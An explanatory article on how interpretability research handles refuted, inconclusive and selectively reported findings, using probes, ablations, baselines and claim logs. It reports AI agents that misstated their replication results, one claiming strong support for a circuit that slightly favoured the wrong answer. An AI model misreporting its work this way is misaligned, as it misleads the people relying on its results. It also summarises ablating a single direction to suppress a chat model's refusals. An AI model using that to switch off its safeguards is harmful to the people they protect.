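# Reporting refuted and inconclusive findings in interpretability research

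## What are refuted and inconclusive findings in interpretability research?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind chatbots and other current AI systems. Engineers design the process that trains a network, but they do not write the rules it follows. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that engineers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. Researchers propose explanations of those mechanisms and test them. A refuted finding is a proposed explanation that some test has contradicted. An inconclusive finding comes from a test that was invalid, or too weak or noisy to settle the matter.

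Every experimental science produces refuted and inconclusive findings. They deserve particular attention in interpretability because a wrong explanation of a network is easy to come up with and hard to recognise. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that researchers in their field have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions, and that a faithful explanation often looks no different from a merely plausible one.

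### What a claim looks like

When a network processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many claims give a meaning to a direction in that space. For example, "this direction encodes refusal" means, roughly, that the activations lie further along the direction when a chatbot is about to decline a request. Other claims give a job to a component, most often an attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another. Examples are "these heads perform the task" and "this head is an induction head", meaning a head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), an unreviewed preprint on small language models, lists several such claims and objects that a sceptic cannot tell from any one of them whether the researcher found the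 mechanism or fitted a story to noise.

For example, a group studying a small chat model might claim that one direction in the model's twelfth layer encodes whether the user has written politely, and that the model relies on this direction to answer politely in return. The claim has two parts, that the direction encodes this information and that the model uses it, and a test of one part may not settle the other.

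### The instruments

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. The group would label several hundred messages as polite or rude and train the probe to predict the label from the activations at layer twelve. If the probe is linear, it also gives a direction in activation space. A good score shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, which is why Sharkey and colleagues want probes used only to generate hypotheses.

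Ablation removes a component's contribution to test whether the behaviour depends on it. Researchers set the component to zero, to its average over many inputs (mean ablation) or to its value on another input (resample ablation). Here the group would remove the politeness direction and count how many replies stay polite.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another to see whether the second run then behaves like the first. A researcher might take a component's activation from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and put it into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The test cannot detect information that the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

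A circuit is a subset of a network's components, such as a few attention heads and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. They usually check how closely the circuit alone reproduces what the whole network does, whether it includes unnecessary parts, and whether it leaves out parts that matter.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses another model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each dictionary feature will have one readable meaning. The re-expression loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing some of GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature sparse autoencoder made the model predict text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

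### Four verdicts

A claim is supported when it passes a test it could have failed. Suppose the model answers 80 of 100 polite messages politely. Removing the politeness direction cuts this to 30, while removing a random direction in the same layer leaves it at 78. The group may call its claim supported for this model, these messages and this way of scoring replies.

A claim is refuted, or "killed" as researchers often say, when a test contradicts it. Suppose a group claims that a model relies on a politeness direction to write polite replies, but 79 of 100 replies stay polite after the group ablates that direction. The same procedure does change the replies when the group applies it to a direction already known to affect them, so the procedure works. The model therefore does not rely on the politeness direction, at least not in the way the group supposed, although a probe may still read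 politeness from it accurately. The group may discover this before publishing, or others may discover it years later.

A finding is inconclusive when the test neither supports nor contradicts the claim. For example, the group may have had only ten messages and seen polite replies fall from eight to six, a change that often happens by chance. Or the ablation may have damaged the model so badly that it wrote gibberish, which can't be scored for politeness. Either result could have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so the first doesn't count as weak support, nor the second as a refutation.

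A claim is retracted when its authors or the journal withdraw it after publication. Suppose the politeness paper is published, and the group then notices that the polite messages in its data were also longer, so the probe may have learned to detect length. If the group withdraws the paper, the claim is both retracted and inconclusive, because a flawed test is not evidence for or against it. Retraction is a publishing decision, whereas the other verdicts describe the state of the evidence. A refuted claim can therefore stay in print indefinitely, and a claim abandoned before publication cannot be retracted.

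Peer review does not settle which of these verdicts applies to a finding. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) opens with two studies that proposed competing explanations of the same mechanism in a network. Both had passed review and looked credible.

A claim can hold up in one wording and fail in another. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that removing one direction from a chat model's activations, at every layer and every position in the text, largely stopped the model from refusing 100 harmful requests, and that adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request was underspecified or beyond the model's abilities, and found that the directions differed. Pushing the model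 along any of them still produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much. The later results support fairly well the claim that one direction is enough to turn refusal up or down, but they contradict the claim that the model represents all refusal by one direction.

### Random baselines and the number of attempts

The invented ablation counted as support only because removing a random direction had so little effect. A random baseline, also called a null, is the score the same measurement gives when the thing claimed is absent, for example with random directions, shuffled labels or an untrained network. Without this baseline, the raw score means very little. Activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a linear probe with 768 inputs can usually classify 200 training messages perfectly under any labelling, even a random one. The probe's score on new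 messages is more informative, especially when compared with the score of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

Verbal explanations need the same check. Researchers often interpret a direction by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that this tends to produce a plausible meaning even for an arbitrary direction. They cite a study of the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.

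A baseline can also overturn a claim. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes MechEvalAgent, an automated system for checking interpretability research. One project it checked claimed to have found a circuit for how models handle unanswerable questions, but the project's own validation results showed that removing the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. It is harder to decide what a baseline must share with the claim's own measurement, such as data, code and amount of searching.

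Searching matters because of simple arithmetic. Under the usual convention, a researcher accepts a result as a finding if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. A false claim therefore passes one test in twenty. Now let the group look for a direction for each of twenty unrelated traits (politeness, sarcasm, impatience and so on), and suppose that the model has no such direction for any of them. Each test correctly comes out negative with probability 0.95. For two independent tests the probability that both do so is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and for twenty it is

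0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

If no real effects exist, twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, chance of producing at least one false finding, and the expected number is 20 × 0.05 = 1. *Multiple significance tests* (1995), a statistical note in the *British Medical Journal*, works through this calculation and gives the classic remedy, the Bonferroni method, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests, the threshold for each falls from 5% to 0.25%, which brings the chance of any false finding back to about 5%.

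The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which is rarely true of tests on one model with one set of texts. When tests tend to succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one false finding drops below 64%, usually by an unknown amount. The expected number of false findings is still one, but they are more likely to occur together. Statisticians also disagree about whether to use the correction, because it makes the interpretation of one result depend on how many other tests the researcher ran, and it causes researchers to miss real effects. But nobody can apply the correction, or argue against applying it, without knowing how many tests there were.

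The same note describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues randomly divided the records of 1,073 past heart patients into two groups that had been treated no differently, then analysed them as though they were a real trial. Survival did not differ significantly overall, but it did among the most severely ill patients, who had three diseased vessels and an abnormal heart contraction. This difference arose by chance, yet a doctor could easily have explained why a better treatment would help those patients most. An interpretability researcher who finds one striking direction after trying many may also have found a chance result, and will probably be able to explain it just as easily.

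### Selective reporting and what it hides

Readers of the politeness paper won't know about the other nineteen traits unless the group mentions them. *Guidance to detect, evaluate and prevent the problem of selective reporting* (Dwan, Williamson and colleagues, 2013) defines selective reporting as choosing which outcomes or analyses to include based on the results. Publication bias applies to whole studies, and *Addressing reporting biases* (Sterne, Egger and colleagues, 2017) defines it as publishing or not publishing findings depending on their nature and direction. Dropping the politeness project because the ablation failed would be publication bias, while publishing the probe's excellent score without the failed ablation would be selective reporting, even if every number in the paper were correct.

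Medicine and psychology have the longest record of measuring how unreported negative results distort the literature. Sterne and colleagues recount that among 74 antidepressant trials, 94% of the published ones were positive, compared with 51% of those known to the US drug regulator. In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results* found support for the first hypothesis in 96% of ordinary papers but only 44% of Registered Reports, a format in which journals decide whether to publish before the results exist. Interpretability has no measurement of comparable size, but selective reporting is familiar there too. Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers looking for circuits go through several rounds of guessing and testing, but their papers rarely show more than the final description. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rigor in AI* that, across AI research, missing negative results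 and hand-picked examples leave others too optimistic about progress.

When refuted and inconclusive findings go unreported, readers can't tell how many hypotheses were tested. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026), an unreviewed preprint on networks trained on biological data, is unusual in reporting this number. Of 141 hypotheses about the shape of these networks' activations, about 70 were clearly negative, 30 were inconclusive and 40 had results at least in the hoped-for direction. Roughly 27 of the 40 beat their main random baseline, and fewer than 15 beat the strictest one. These are one project's assessments of its own results, and the proportions may differ elsewhere. Still, a paper reporting only the 40 encouraging results would have suggested that such structure is common, when only about one hypothesis in ten held up.

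Leaving findings unpublished also means they can't warn other researchers. In 1980 investigators found more deaths among heart-attack patients who received a certain type of drug against irregular heartbeat, but they thought the result was due to chance and did not publish it. Sterne and colleagues write that publishing it would have helped doctors recognise the danger of these drugs sooner. A smaller example from interpretability concerns attribution patching, a quicker approximation that researchers often use because activation patching takes too long to run on every component separately. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports that near the end of training the approximation's scores ran opposite to the effects measured by activation patching. Researchers who rely on the approximation would want to know that, even from a single preprint. Negative and partial results of this size seldom amount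 to a paper, and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes a shared reviewing platform to hold them. Some groups have begun to keep claim logs, which are dated records of every claim they tested and the result.

When a paper leaves out the cases where a true claim fails, readers can't tell how far the claim applies. Suppose the politeness direction works in English, has no effect in German and cannot be found in a larger model. A paper that reports only the English experiment is accurate, but its readers will reasonably expect to find the direction in other models.

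## How does selective reporting happen, and how common is it?

Selective reporting usually arises from the many small choices researchers make while testing a claim about a network, and rarely from a decision to hide something. Researchers often make these choices after seeing some of the data, and the results can influence them without their noticing. Papers usually report only the final version of each choice.

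### The choices behind one claim

Suppose the group with the politeness direction moves to a model with 32 layers. It has to pick a layer. It also has to pick a position in the text, because the model splits text into short pieces called tokens and keeps separate activations for each one. Three reasonable options are the last token of the message, the token with the most polite word, and an average over all tokens. The group can ablate the direction in three ways (zero, mean or resample). Finally it needs a metric, which might be the share of replies that stay polite or the probability that the model opens its reply with a polite word. The options multiply:

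32 layers × 3 positions × 3 ablation types × 2 metrics = 576 analyses.

All 576 test the same claim, and a reviewer would probably accept any of them. Researchers routinely make decisions of this kind. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes the usual way to find a circuit, which starts with choosing a behaviour, a dataset and a metric. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reviews the different ways researchers ablate a network when they score a circuit.

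The count also leaves out some choices. A second set of prompts would double it to 1,152. If the group looks for politeness among the features of a sparse autoencoder, it also has to choose a dictionary size, and three possible sizes would bring the total to 3,456. Someone then has to decide which examples to print in the paper. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) applies the same multiplication to studies of AI agents, where researchers choose the prompt, the model, the number of retries, the way of reading answers and the metric.

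If the model has no politeness direction, running all 576 analyses at the 5% level would produce about 29 false positives on average. Many would be in adjacent layers, because neighbouring layers have similar activations. Chance can therefore produce a run of five adjacent layers that all seem to encode politeness, which looks more convincing than one isolated layer.

This matters even if nobody runs all 576 analyses. More often, a researcher tries one analysis, sees nothing, suspects the set-up and tries another. Ten independent attempts would give about a 40% chance of a false success. Every switch may have a good reason. Zero ablation, for example, can push activations to values that never normally occur in the model, so mean ablation is a sensible next step. But the researcher stops looking for faults once the result looks right, and may sincerely remember the earlier attempts as debugging.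 Psychologists call such choices researcher degrees of freedom. As *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* recounts, Simmons and colleagues argued in 2011 that leaving them undisclosed can greatly inflate the rate of false findings.

The unreported analyses would be useful even if the reported one were sound. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), researchers should ask how much their interpretation of each finding depends on how they measured it. A politeness effect that appears in 400 of the 576 analyses deserves more trust than one that appears in 30, but readers can't tell which kind they are looking at if a paper reports only one analysis.

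### Hand-picked examples

Complaints about how researchers choose examples go back the furthest. In 2020, Morcos and Leavitt argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that researchers had too often relied on intuition and striking images instead of tests that a claim could fail. A vivid picture makes people feel strongly that they understand a network, whether or not the picture is accurate. Nobody can inspect pictures for every model, input and setting, so researchers look at a few and may unintentionally pick the most striking ones.

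One of Morcos and Leavitt's two case studies concerns single neurons. Researchers often describe a neuron by the image that activates it most, or by an image generated to activate it as strongly as possible. Morcos and Leavitt repeat Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to random static. The image generated for that neuron may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static. They also describe a "sentiment neuron", which one group found to track whether a text was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest later removed this neuron, and the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. The other case study covers saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. In one experiment, seeing such maps did not help people predict what the network would do.

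Morcos and Leavitt rewrite a bad hypothesis in stages. The first version, "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function, can't be tested because nobody has said what "foundation" means. The second, "We should find feature-selective neurons", is testable but weak, because chance alone would produce some. Their strongest version predicts that removing neurons that respond to curves will lower accuracy on round objects, and that removing the more selective ones will lower it more. They also give an alternative hypothesis, that the network stores curves as a direction across many neurons, which predicts that removing that direction will do more damage than removing single neurons. A gallery of images couldn't show which hypothesis is right. Their argument about what makes a good test is persuasive, but they chose their two case studies as warnings, so the studies can't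 show how common the problem was.

A label can also fit the examples in a paper but few others. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked an attention head that an earlier paper had called a "previous-token head", meaning one that attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 examples from a large collection of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. This doesn't imply that the earlier researchers hid anything. They were studying one narrow task, and the label may have fit its prompts better than it fits text in general.

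In May 2024 critics questioned the use of examples by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its researchers had trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and named some of the resulting features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. On 5 May, before the paper on this work came out, the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about it, each with a probability. When the paper came out on 21 May, he judged in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024) that three of the ten had come true. His probabilities added up to 3.74, so he scored the paper 0.74 below his expectations.

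Casper praised the paper's "brilliant experiments" but wrote that it relied on illustrative examples and "cherry-picked proofs of concept", as much earlier work had. He thought general statements, such as the claim that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models, oversold the results. He also complained that the paper didn't show the method could compete with others on a practical task, and that it left out earlier work on interpretability illusions. He had begun to wonder whether the research was partly "safety washing", meaning work that a company presents as safety research to improve its image.

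Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied on only one point and did not address the choice of examples. Casper had linked the publicity around Anthropic's work to a policy document in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the "black box" problem of AI had been solved. Cody Rushing thought this unfair to Anthropic, whose researchers had said openly that much remained to be done. Nanda agreed and blamed the firm. Casper accepted most of this but maintained that broad claims about interpretable features had contributed to the misconception.

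Other commenters discussed the research itself. Chris Leong thought the criticism was too strong because it was important to learn whether the method worked on large models at all. He also saw some value in eye-catching results that drew people to the field. He later softened his objection. Ryan Greenblatt found the work useful but shared some of Casper's concerns. He thought people had systematically overrated this line of research, which seemed bad for a field that aims to detect subtle and dangerous failures. When Zack Davis asked whether steering the model with its features counted as a practical task, Casper answered that Anthropic had not started with a fixed list of changes to make and had not compared its method with existing ways of making them.

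Much of this disagreement is about which claim the examples were meant to support. A few good examples are enough to show that readable features exist in a large model, so Leong's defence works for that claim, but they can't show that a feature means what its name suggests whenever it is active. The online tool also displayed texts that activated Anthropic's "AI risk" feature only weakly. Aaron Scher expected these to be only weakly relevant but found some that were plainly about AI risk, though he noted that he had cherry-picked this counterexample. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes, raises the opposite problem that most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

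### Metrics, hypotheses and failed runs

Hand-picked examples affect what readers see of a result, but choosing a metric after the fact can change the result itself. Researchers often measure an ablation's effect by the logit difference, which is the gap between the logits of the right next word and a wrong one. Logits are the raw scores a model gives candidate next words before converting them into probabilities. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* warns that switching from logits to probabilities can change which components rank as most important.

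Selective reporting can happen through the choice of metric, as in this invented example with two prompts and two candidate words. On the first prompt, the logit difference between the right and wrong words is 6, and removing attention head A lowers it to 3. On the second, the difference is 0.75, and removing head B lowers it to −0.75. Removing either head has no effect on the other prompt. By logit difference, head A matters twice as much as head B (a drop of 3 against 1.5). But removing A cuts the probability of the right word only from 99.8% to 95.3%, while removing B cuts it from 67.9% to 32.1%, a drop about eight times as large. Both metrics are legitimate. If a group computes both and reports only the one that favours the head it has been studying, readers won't know that the other reverses the ranking.

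Researchers can also write a hypothesis to fit a result they already have, which is called HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known). *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) describes it as a habit in machine learning. Suppose the group ablates the politeness direction at every layer, finds an effect only at layer 21, and then writes an introduction explaining why politeness ought to appear late in the network. The data suggested the hypothesis, so the same data can't also test it, but readers will think the group made a prediction that could have failed. Exploring is fine if the paper calls it exploration and someone tests the idea on new messages. Preregistration would show whether the hypothesis came before the result.

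Dropping failed runs can make a result look more consistent than it was. Suppose a group trains a sparse autoencoder five times from different random starting points, and a politeness feature appears in two of the five. The group decides that the other three runs trained badly and reports that the feature appeared in both of its runs. The three may well have trained badly, but researchers usually check disappointing runs for faults more closely than pleasing ones, so a fault in the two successes could go unnoticed. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* attributes missing negative results both to researchers' reluctance to report them and to journals' preferences, and notes that the two are hard to separate. It adds that without the negative results it is harder to work out what caused the positive ones.

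### How common is it?

Searches turn up no study of what share of interpretability experiments fail and go unpublished, although they may have missed one. Measuring this would require a list of all the experiments that researchers began, which drug regulators have for clinical trials but interpretability researchers lack.

The closest measurement comes from a neighbouring field, which uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow in the hope of being faster than conventional software. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, compared two groups of papers from this field. The first was 76 papers that claimed to beat conventional software on speed or amount of computation, and 61 of them (80%) gave that comparison in the abstract. The second was a random sample of 60 papers on a method that, in McGreivy and Hakim's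 judgment, its own users believe to be slower. Only 5 of those (8%) gave the comparison in the abstract, and only 7 (12%) gave it anywhere.

McGreivy and Hakim also read a random sample of abstracts from this field. Of the 232 that mentioned results, 220 (94.8%) mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both positive and negative ones, and none mentioned only negative ones. For comparison, *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an analysis by Fanelli of over 4,600 papers from many disciplines, in which the positive share peaked at 88.6% in 2005, though the two counts used different methods. The positive results in the fluid papers were also often weak. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat conventional software, 60 had compared their method with a poor version of it.

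McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of reporting bias, not proof, but the gap between 80% and 8% is hard to explain any other way. Interpretability probably has reporting bias too, since its researchers face similar rewards for positive results. The figures don't apply to it, though, because the study depended on a comparison that every paper in both groups had reason to report, and interpretability papers have no equivalent.

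Two studies have counted how papers in explainable AI, which overlaps with interpretability, support their explanations. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviewed papers from 2014 to 2020 and found that 33% evaluated their method with anecdotal evidence alone, a share that was falling, while 58% used some quantitative evaluation. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) followed up one of Morcos and Leavitt's complaints, that researchers seldom check whether explanations help people. Of 237 papers whose keywords suggested that people had taken part, 54% had tested their explanations on people. The study estimates that these make up 0.7% of all explainable AI papers. The true share is probably higher, since the keywords will have missed some papers and the 2022 review found user studies in about 20% of its papers.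 Accepting anecdotes as evidence leaves plenty of room for hand-picking, but neither study examined what the papers left out.

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), an unreviewed preprint that audits ten mechanistic interpretability papers, has the same limitation. Lin and Liu checked whether papers that make causal claims state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment's result would show that the claimed cause is the real one. For example, suppose a model's replies turn rude after researchers remove its politeness direction. To conclude that the model uses that direction, they have to assume that the removal disturbed nothing else the replies depend on. One coder rated each paper on four dimensions.

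| Dimension | Codes | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| A. Claim in the abstract | Explicitly causal with a stated basis / explicitly causal without one / implicitly causal / association only | 0 / 2 / 8 / 0 |
| B. Assumptions in the main text | Separate section / partial discussion / none | 0 / 6 / 4 |
| C. Test that could count against the claim | Yes / only a check of how the result changes under other conditions / none | 0 / 3 / 7 |
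| D. Validation score offered in place of the assumptions | Yes / partly / no | 5 / 3 / 2 |

Dimension D concerns scores such as faithfulness, the degree to which a circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour. An explanation can score highly and still be wrong, because another part of the model may be able to produce the same behaviour. The two papers that distinguished the score from the assumptions were both criticisms of existing methods.

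Lin and Liu give the example of researchers who assumed, without saying so, that a sparse autoencoder's dictionary recovers the model's own features. This assumption later failed when Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same model. The choice of dictionary size therefore affects which claims a group can make.

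Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, so the counts aren't estimates for the field. They also had two people code thirty papers, and none was coded as having a separate assumptions section. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, and an abstract would seldom reveal whether the main text has such a section, so this zero adds little to the zero from the first ten papers. Of the thirty, 19 or 26 used a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how the audit resolved disagreements. The coders' agreement on whether papers disclosed assumptions was only 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

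The audit measures disclosure, not selective reporting. A paper could list every assumption but report only one of its 576 analyses, or report all 576 without stating their assumptions. Even dimension C shows only that a paper contains no test that could have counted against its claim, not whether the authors ran one and left it out.

MechEvalAgent comes closer, because it re-runs code. *The Story is Not the Science* applied it to thirty research outputs. Ten were attempts by AI agents to replicate published work, ten were AI agents' answers to open-ended questions, and ten were repositories written by human researchers. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that the evidence did not support. In 23.3%, the code did not match the stated plan. The system ran each check three times and counted a failure if any run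 failed, which raises these rates. It also counted a crash caused by a missing software package as a failure. Three human experts agreed with over 80% of its judgements, but all three were among the paper's own authors.

The individual cases are more informative than the rates. One agent, replicating a study of how a model predicts acronyms, scored its circuit on only the first 20 examples and did not disclose this. The score was 0.66, and it rose to 0.72 when MechEvalAgent used all the data, so the undisclosed choice had not inflated the score. This was poor reporting, but nothing suggests that the agent chose the subset because of its score.

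Another agent was replicating a well-known circuit that picks the right name to end sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It reported that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, but by its own measurement the circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's preference for the right name, meaning that the circuit alone slightly favoured the wrong one. The agent may have been repeating a conclusion it had memorised from the published work. In a third project, human judges found that a neuron's reported benefit of +0.13 came from a single translation task, although readers would have taken it for an average over all the tasks.

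All three cases come from AI agents, so they are weak evidence of how often human researchers do the same. One of the human repositories lacked the code for two of the paper's experiments, which stops others from checking those results but doesn't show that anyone selected them. Re-running a repository tests only the analyses its authors kept, not the runs they deleted or the metrics they tried and removed before sharing the code.

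## Why do research groups keep logs of refuted claims?

If researchers delete a failed run without writing down the result, others have no record of it. They can record the result and the reason for the verdict in a claim log, where the entry stays regardless of what the group publishes later.

Groups keep such logs to tell readers how many ideas they tried, to avoid repeating failed ideas, to learn where a method stops working, and to give people a reason to trust the claims they did not refute. Five papers from 2026 contain logs that serve these purposes, though all five are unreviewed preprints and three have a single author. Only two try to explain what happens inside a network, and a third uses a signal from inside networks to make forecasts. The other two are about fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and finding relevant code for a model that repairs bugs, so they are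 useful for judging how logs work but not for judging interpretability.

### An AI loop that tested 141 hypotheses

The longest of these logs is in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, which Ihor Kendiukhov of the University of Tübingen published in February 2026. It is about scGPT and Geneformer, two networks trained on measurements of which genes are active in individual cells. At each layer, these networks have a list of activations for each gene, so the genes form a cloud of points. Kendiukhov wanted to know whether the shape of the cloud reflects biology, and in particular whether it reveals which genes regulate others (switch them on or off). "Shape" could mean distances, clusters, loops, curvature and much else, so a researcher could easily try a hundred such properties and report only the five that worked.

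Kendiukhov automated the search with a loop of two roles, both run on OpenAI's Codex 5.3 model. The executor received a hypothesis, wrote and ran the experiment, and returned a report with effect sizes, comparisons with nulls and a verdict. The brainstormer read the results of every earlier round and proposed two to four new hypotheses. The loop completed 52 rounds and tested 141 hypotheses.

Most of the experiments tested whether some property of the cloud could separate gene pairs known to regulate each other from other pairs. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen regulating pair ranks above a randomly chosen other pair, so random guessing scores 0.5. Kendiukhov usually reports the gain over a simpler measure, and the gains tend to be small. For example, measuring distance along the curved surface of the cloud instead of in a straight line added about 0.013.

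With gains this small, the verdict depends heavily on the random baseline, and Kendiukhov used several. Each one scrambles something different.

| Null | What it scrambles | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Feature shuffle | The values of each coordinate, among the genes | The spread of values in each coordinate |
| Label permutation | Which gene pairs count as regulating | The number of regulating pairs |
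| Rewiring | Which genes are neighbours in the cloud | How many neighbours each gene has |
| Coexpression matching | The labels, but only among pairs that are active together to a similar degree and have similar numbers of neighbours | The tendency of genes that are active in the same cells to lie close together |

The feature shuffle is the easiest to beat because it destroys the whole shape of the cloud, so almost any real structure looks impressive by comparison. Coexpression matching is much harder to beat because genes that are active in the same cells lie close together in the cloud whether or not one regulates the other. A test that doesn't account for this shared activity can give a false positive for regulation.

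For each null, the loop repeats the scrambling many times and takes the score that 95% of the scrambled versions fall below as the threshold the real score has to beat. The strictest audit uses the highest threshold from any null. Suppose a property has a gain of 0.030, and the four thresholds are 0.004, 0.010, 0.021 and 0.034. The property beats the first three nulls, and a paper could truthfully report any of those results, but the property fails the strictest audit by 0.004.

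The search for loops, places where genes form a ring around a hole, shows why it matters to record negative results. In lung data, 11 of scGPT's 12 layers had significantly more loop structure than feature-shuffled data, but none of 24 tests against rewired neighbours was significant. The paper lists the first result among its robust findings and the second among its key negative ones. Both entries are accurate, and a reader needs both to understand that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours.

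At least 15 hypotheses had large raw gains, above 0.03, that disappeared under stricter nulls. One of them, a set of rules linking geometry to known biology, had a gain of 0.112, among the largest in the project. Its gain was positive in all six combinations of tissue and data split but beat the null in only one. Another had a positive gain in all 24 of its tests, averaging 0.079, but did not beat the null in any of the six combinations.

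The strongest survivor combined the clusters in the cloud with a database of which genes switch others on or off. It added 0.094 and was positive in all 22 tests. When the loop tried to improve it by adding more biological databases, the raw gain rose to 0.134, but the number of combinations that beat the null fell to zero out of nine. Someone who recorded only the gain would have counted every addition as progress.

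In the strictest audit, the average result fell 0.005 short of the threshold, and only three of nine combinations passed. On average, immune tissue data passed but lung tissue data did not. Kendiukhov suggests that regulation in the immune system may be unusually modular, or that the databases describe immune genes better, in which case missing labels could explain some of the lung failures.

### The number of attempts

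The paper's final count was about 70 negative, 30 inconclusive and 40 positive in direction. Roughly 27 of the 40 beat their main null, and fewer than 15 passed the strictest audit. The paper's first chart has different totals (63 negative, 21 inconclusive or partial, 27 positive) because it covers only 111 hypotheses. The remaining 30 tested variations in method across several groups of hypotheses. The paper doesn't list the 27 individually, so readers have to identify them from the reports in the project's repository.

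These totals allow a rough check against chance. If all 141 hypotheses were false and each had a 5% chance of passing, the expected number of passes would be

141 × 0.05 ≈ 7.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for 27 passes, although several of them may well be false. The number that survived the strictest audit is closer to what chance could produce. If 14 survived and the tests were independent, chance alone would produce that many only about once in a hundred times. A property is also less likely to beat every null by luck than to beat one. But the tests weren't independent, because they used the same tissues and databases and the brainstormer chose each round's hypotheses after seeing earlier results. One quirk of the data could therefore have let several false hypotheses through together. Some of the survivors are probably real, and a few probably are not.

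Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also count their results in *The Free-Recipe Limit*. They ran 761 fine-tuning runs to test whether the order and mixing of training material affect what a model learns, and they count 94 quantitative results in the paper. A Bonferroni correction for 94 results requires an effect of about 3.5 standard errors instead of the usual two. The weakest of their main results from three repetitions is at 3.86 standard errors, but they point out that this figure uses a noise level estimated once for the whole project. The result would fail the correction if the noise were estimated from those three repetitions alone.

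Logs of refuted claims also show why searching harder produces more impressive winners. Suppose that several training recipes are equally good, and that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The gap between the best and worst scores averages about 1.1 points with two recipes and about 3.7 with twenty. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested six pairs of mathematical skills to see whether it mattered which skill a model learned first. The largest effect was −0.062, which exceeded the 0.054 that their design could reliably detect, but two more runs of the same procedure gave +0.010 and −0.015.

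### Avoiding repeats

Research groups forget what they have tried, especially when people leave. The problem is worse for AI agents, because a language model has no access to the results of earlier runs unless someone supplies them. Kendiukhov had the brainstormer agent read all earlier results, including negative ones, so that it would not propose the same test twice and would abandon lines of work that kept failing.

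The loop still returned to one question, trying 19 methods of working out which point in one network's cloud corresponds to which gene in the other's. According to the paper, none matched more than 1% of genes correctly. The one partial success used a different measure, worked in two of three tissues and then failed to replicate. A log can't show whether the loop was repeating a bad idea or trying to rescue a reasonable one, but it does let another group skip those 19 methods, or at least begin by asking why they all failed.

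Logs can also stop a group from repeating other people's work. Adkins and Trapaidze (2026), in *The Recall Trap*, studied how to choose which code snippets a language model sees when it repairs a bug. Four of the 15 entries in their registry are ideas they set aside because someone else had already published them. One of these was that a model often receives the right file but the wrong lines.

Researchers also report such results informally. In 2025 an independent researcher on sabbatical wrote a short post about projects that had mostly failed. In one, the researcher tested whether language models multiply numbers with the method an earlier study had found them using for addition, which arranges numbers along a helix. The researcher found a direction that tracked the logarithm of a number, but could not show by ablation that it had a significant effect, and found no sign of the helix's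 angles. In another, the researcher measured how many random facts a small network could memorise and got about two bits per parameter, which turned out to be a standard result. Neither finding would be enough for a paper, but reporting them could save other people a few weeks of work.

### Where a method breaks

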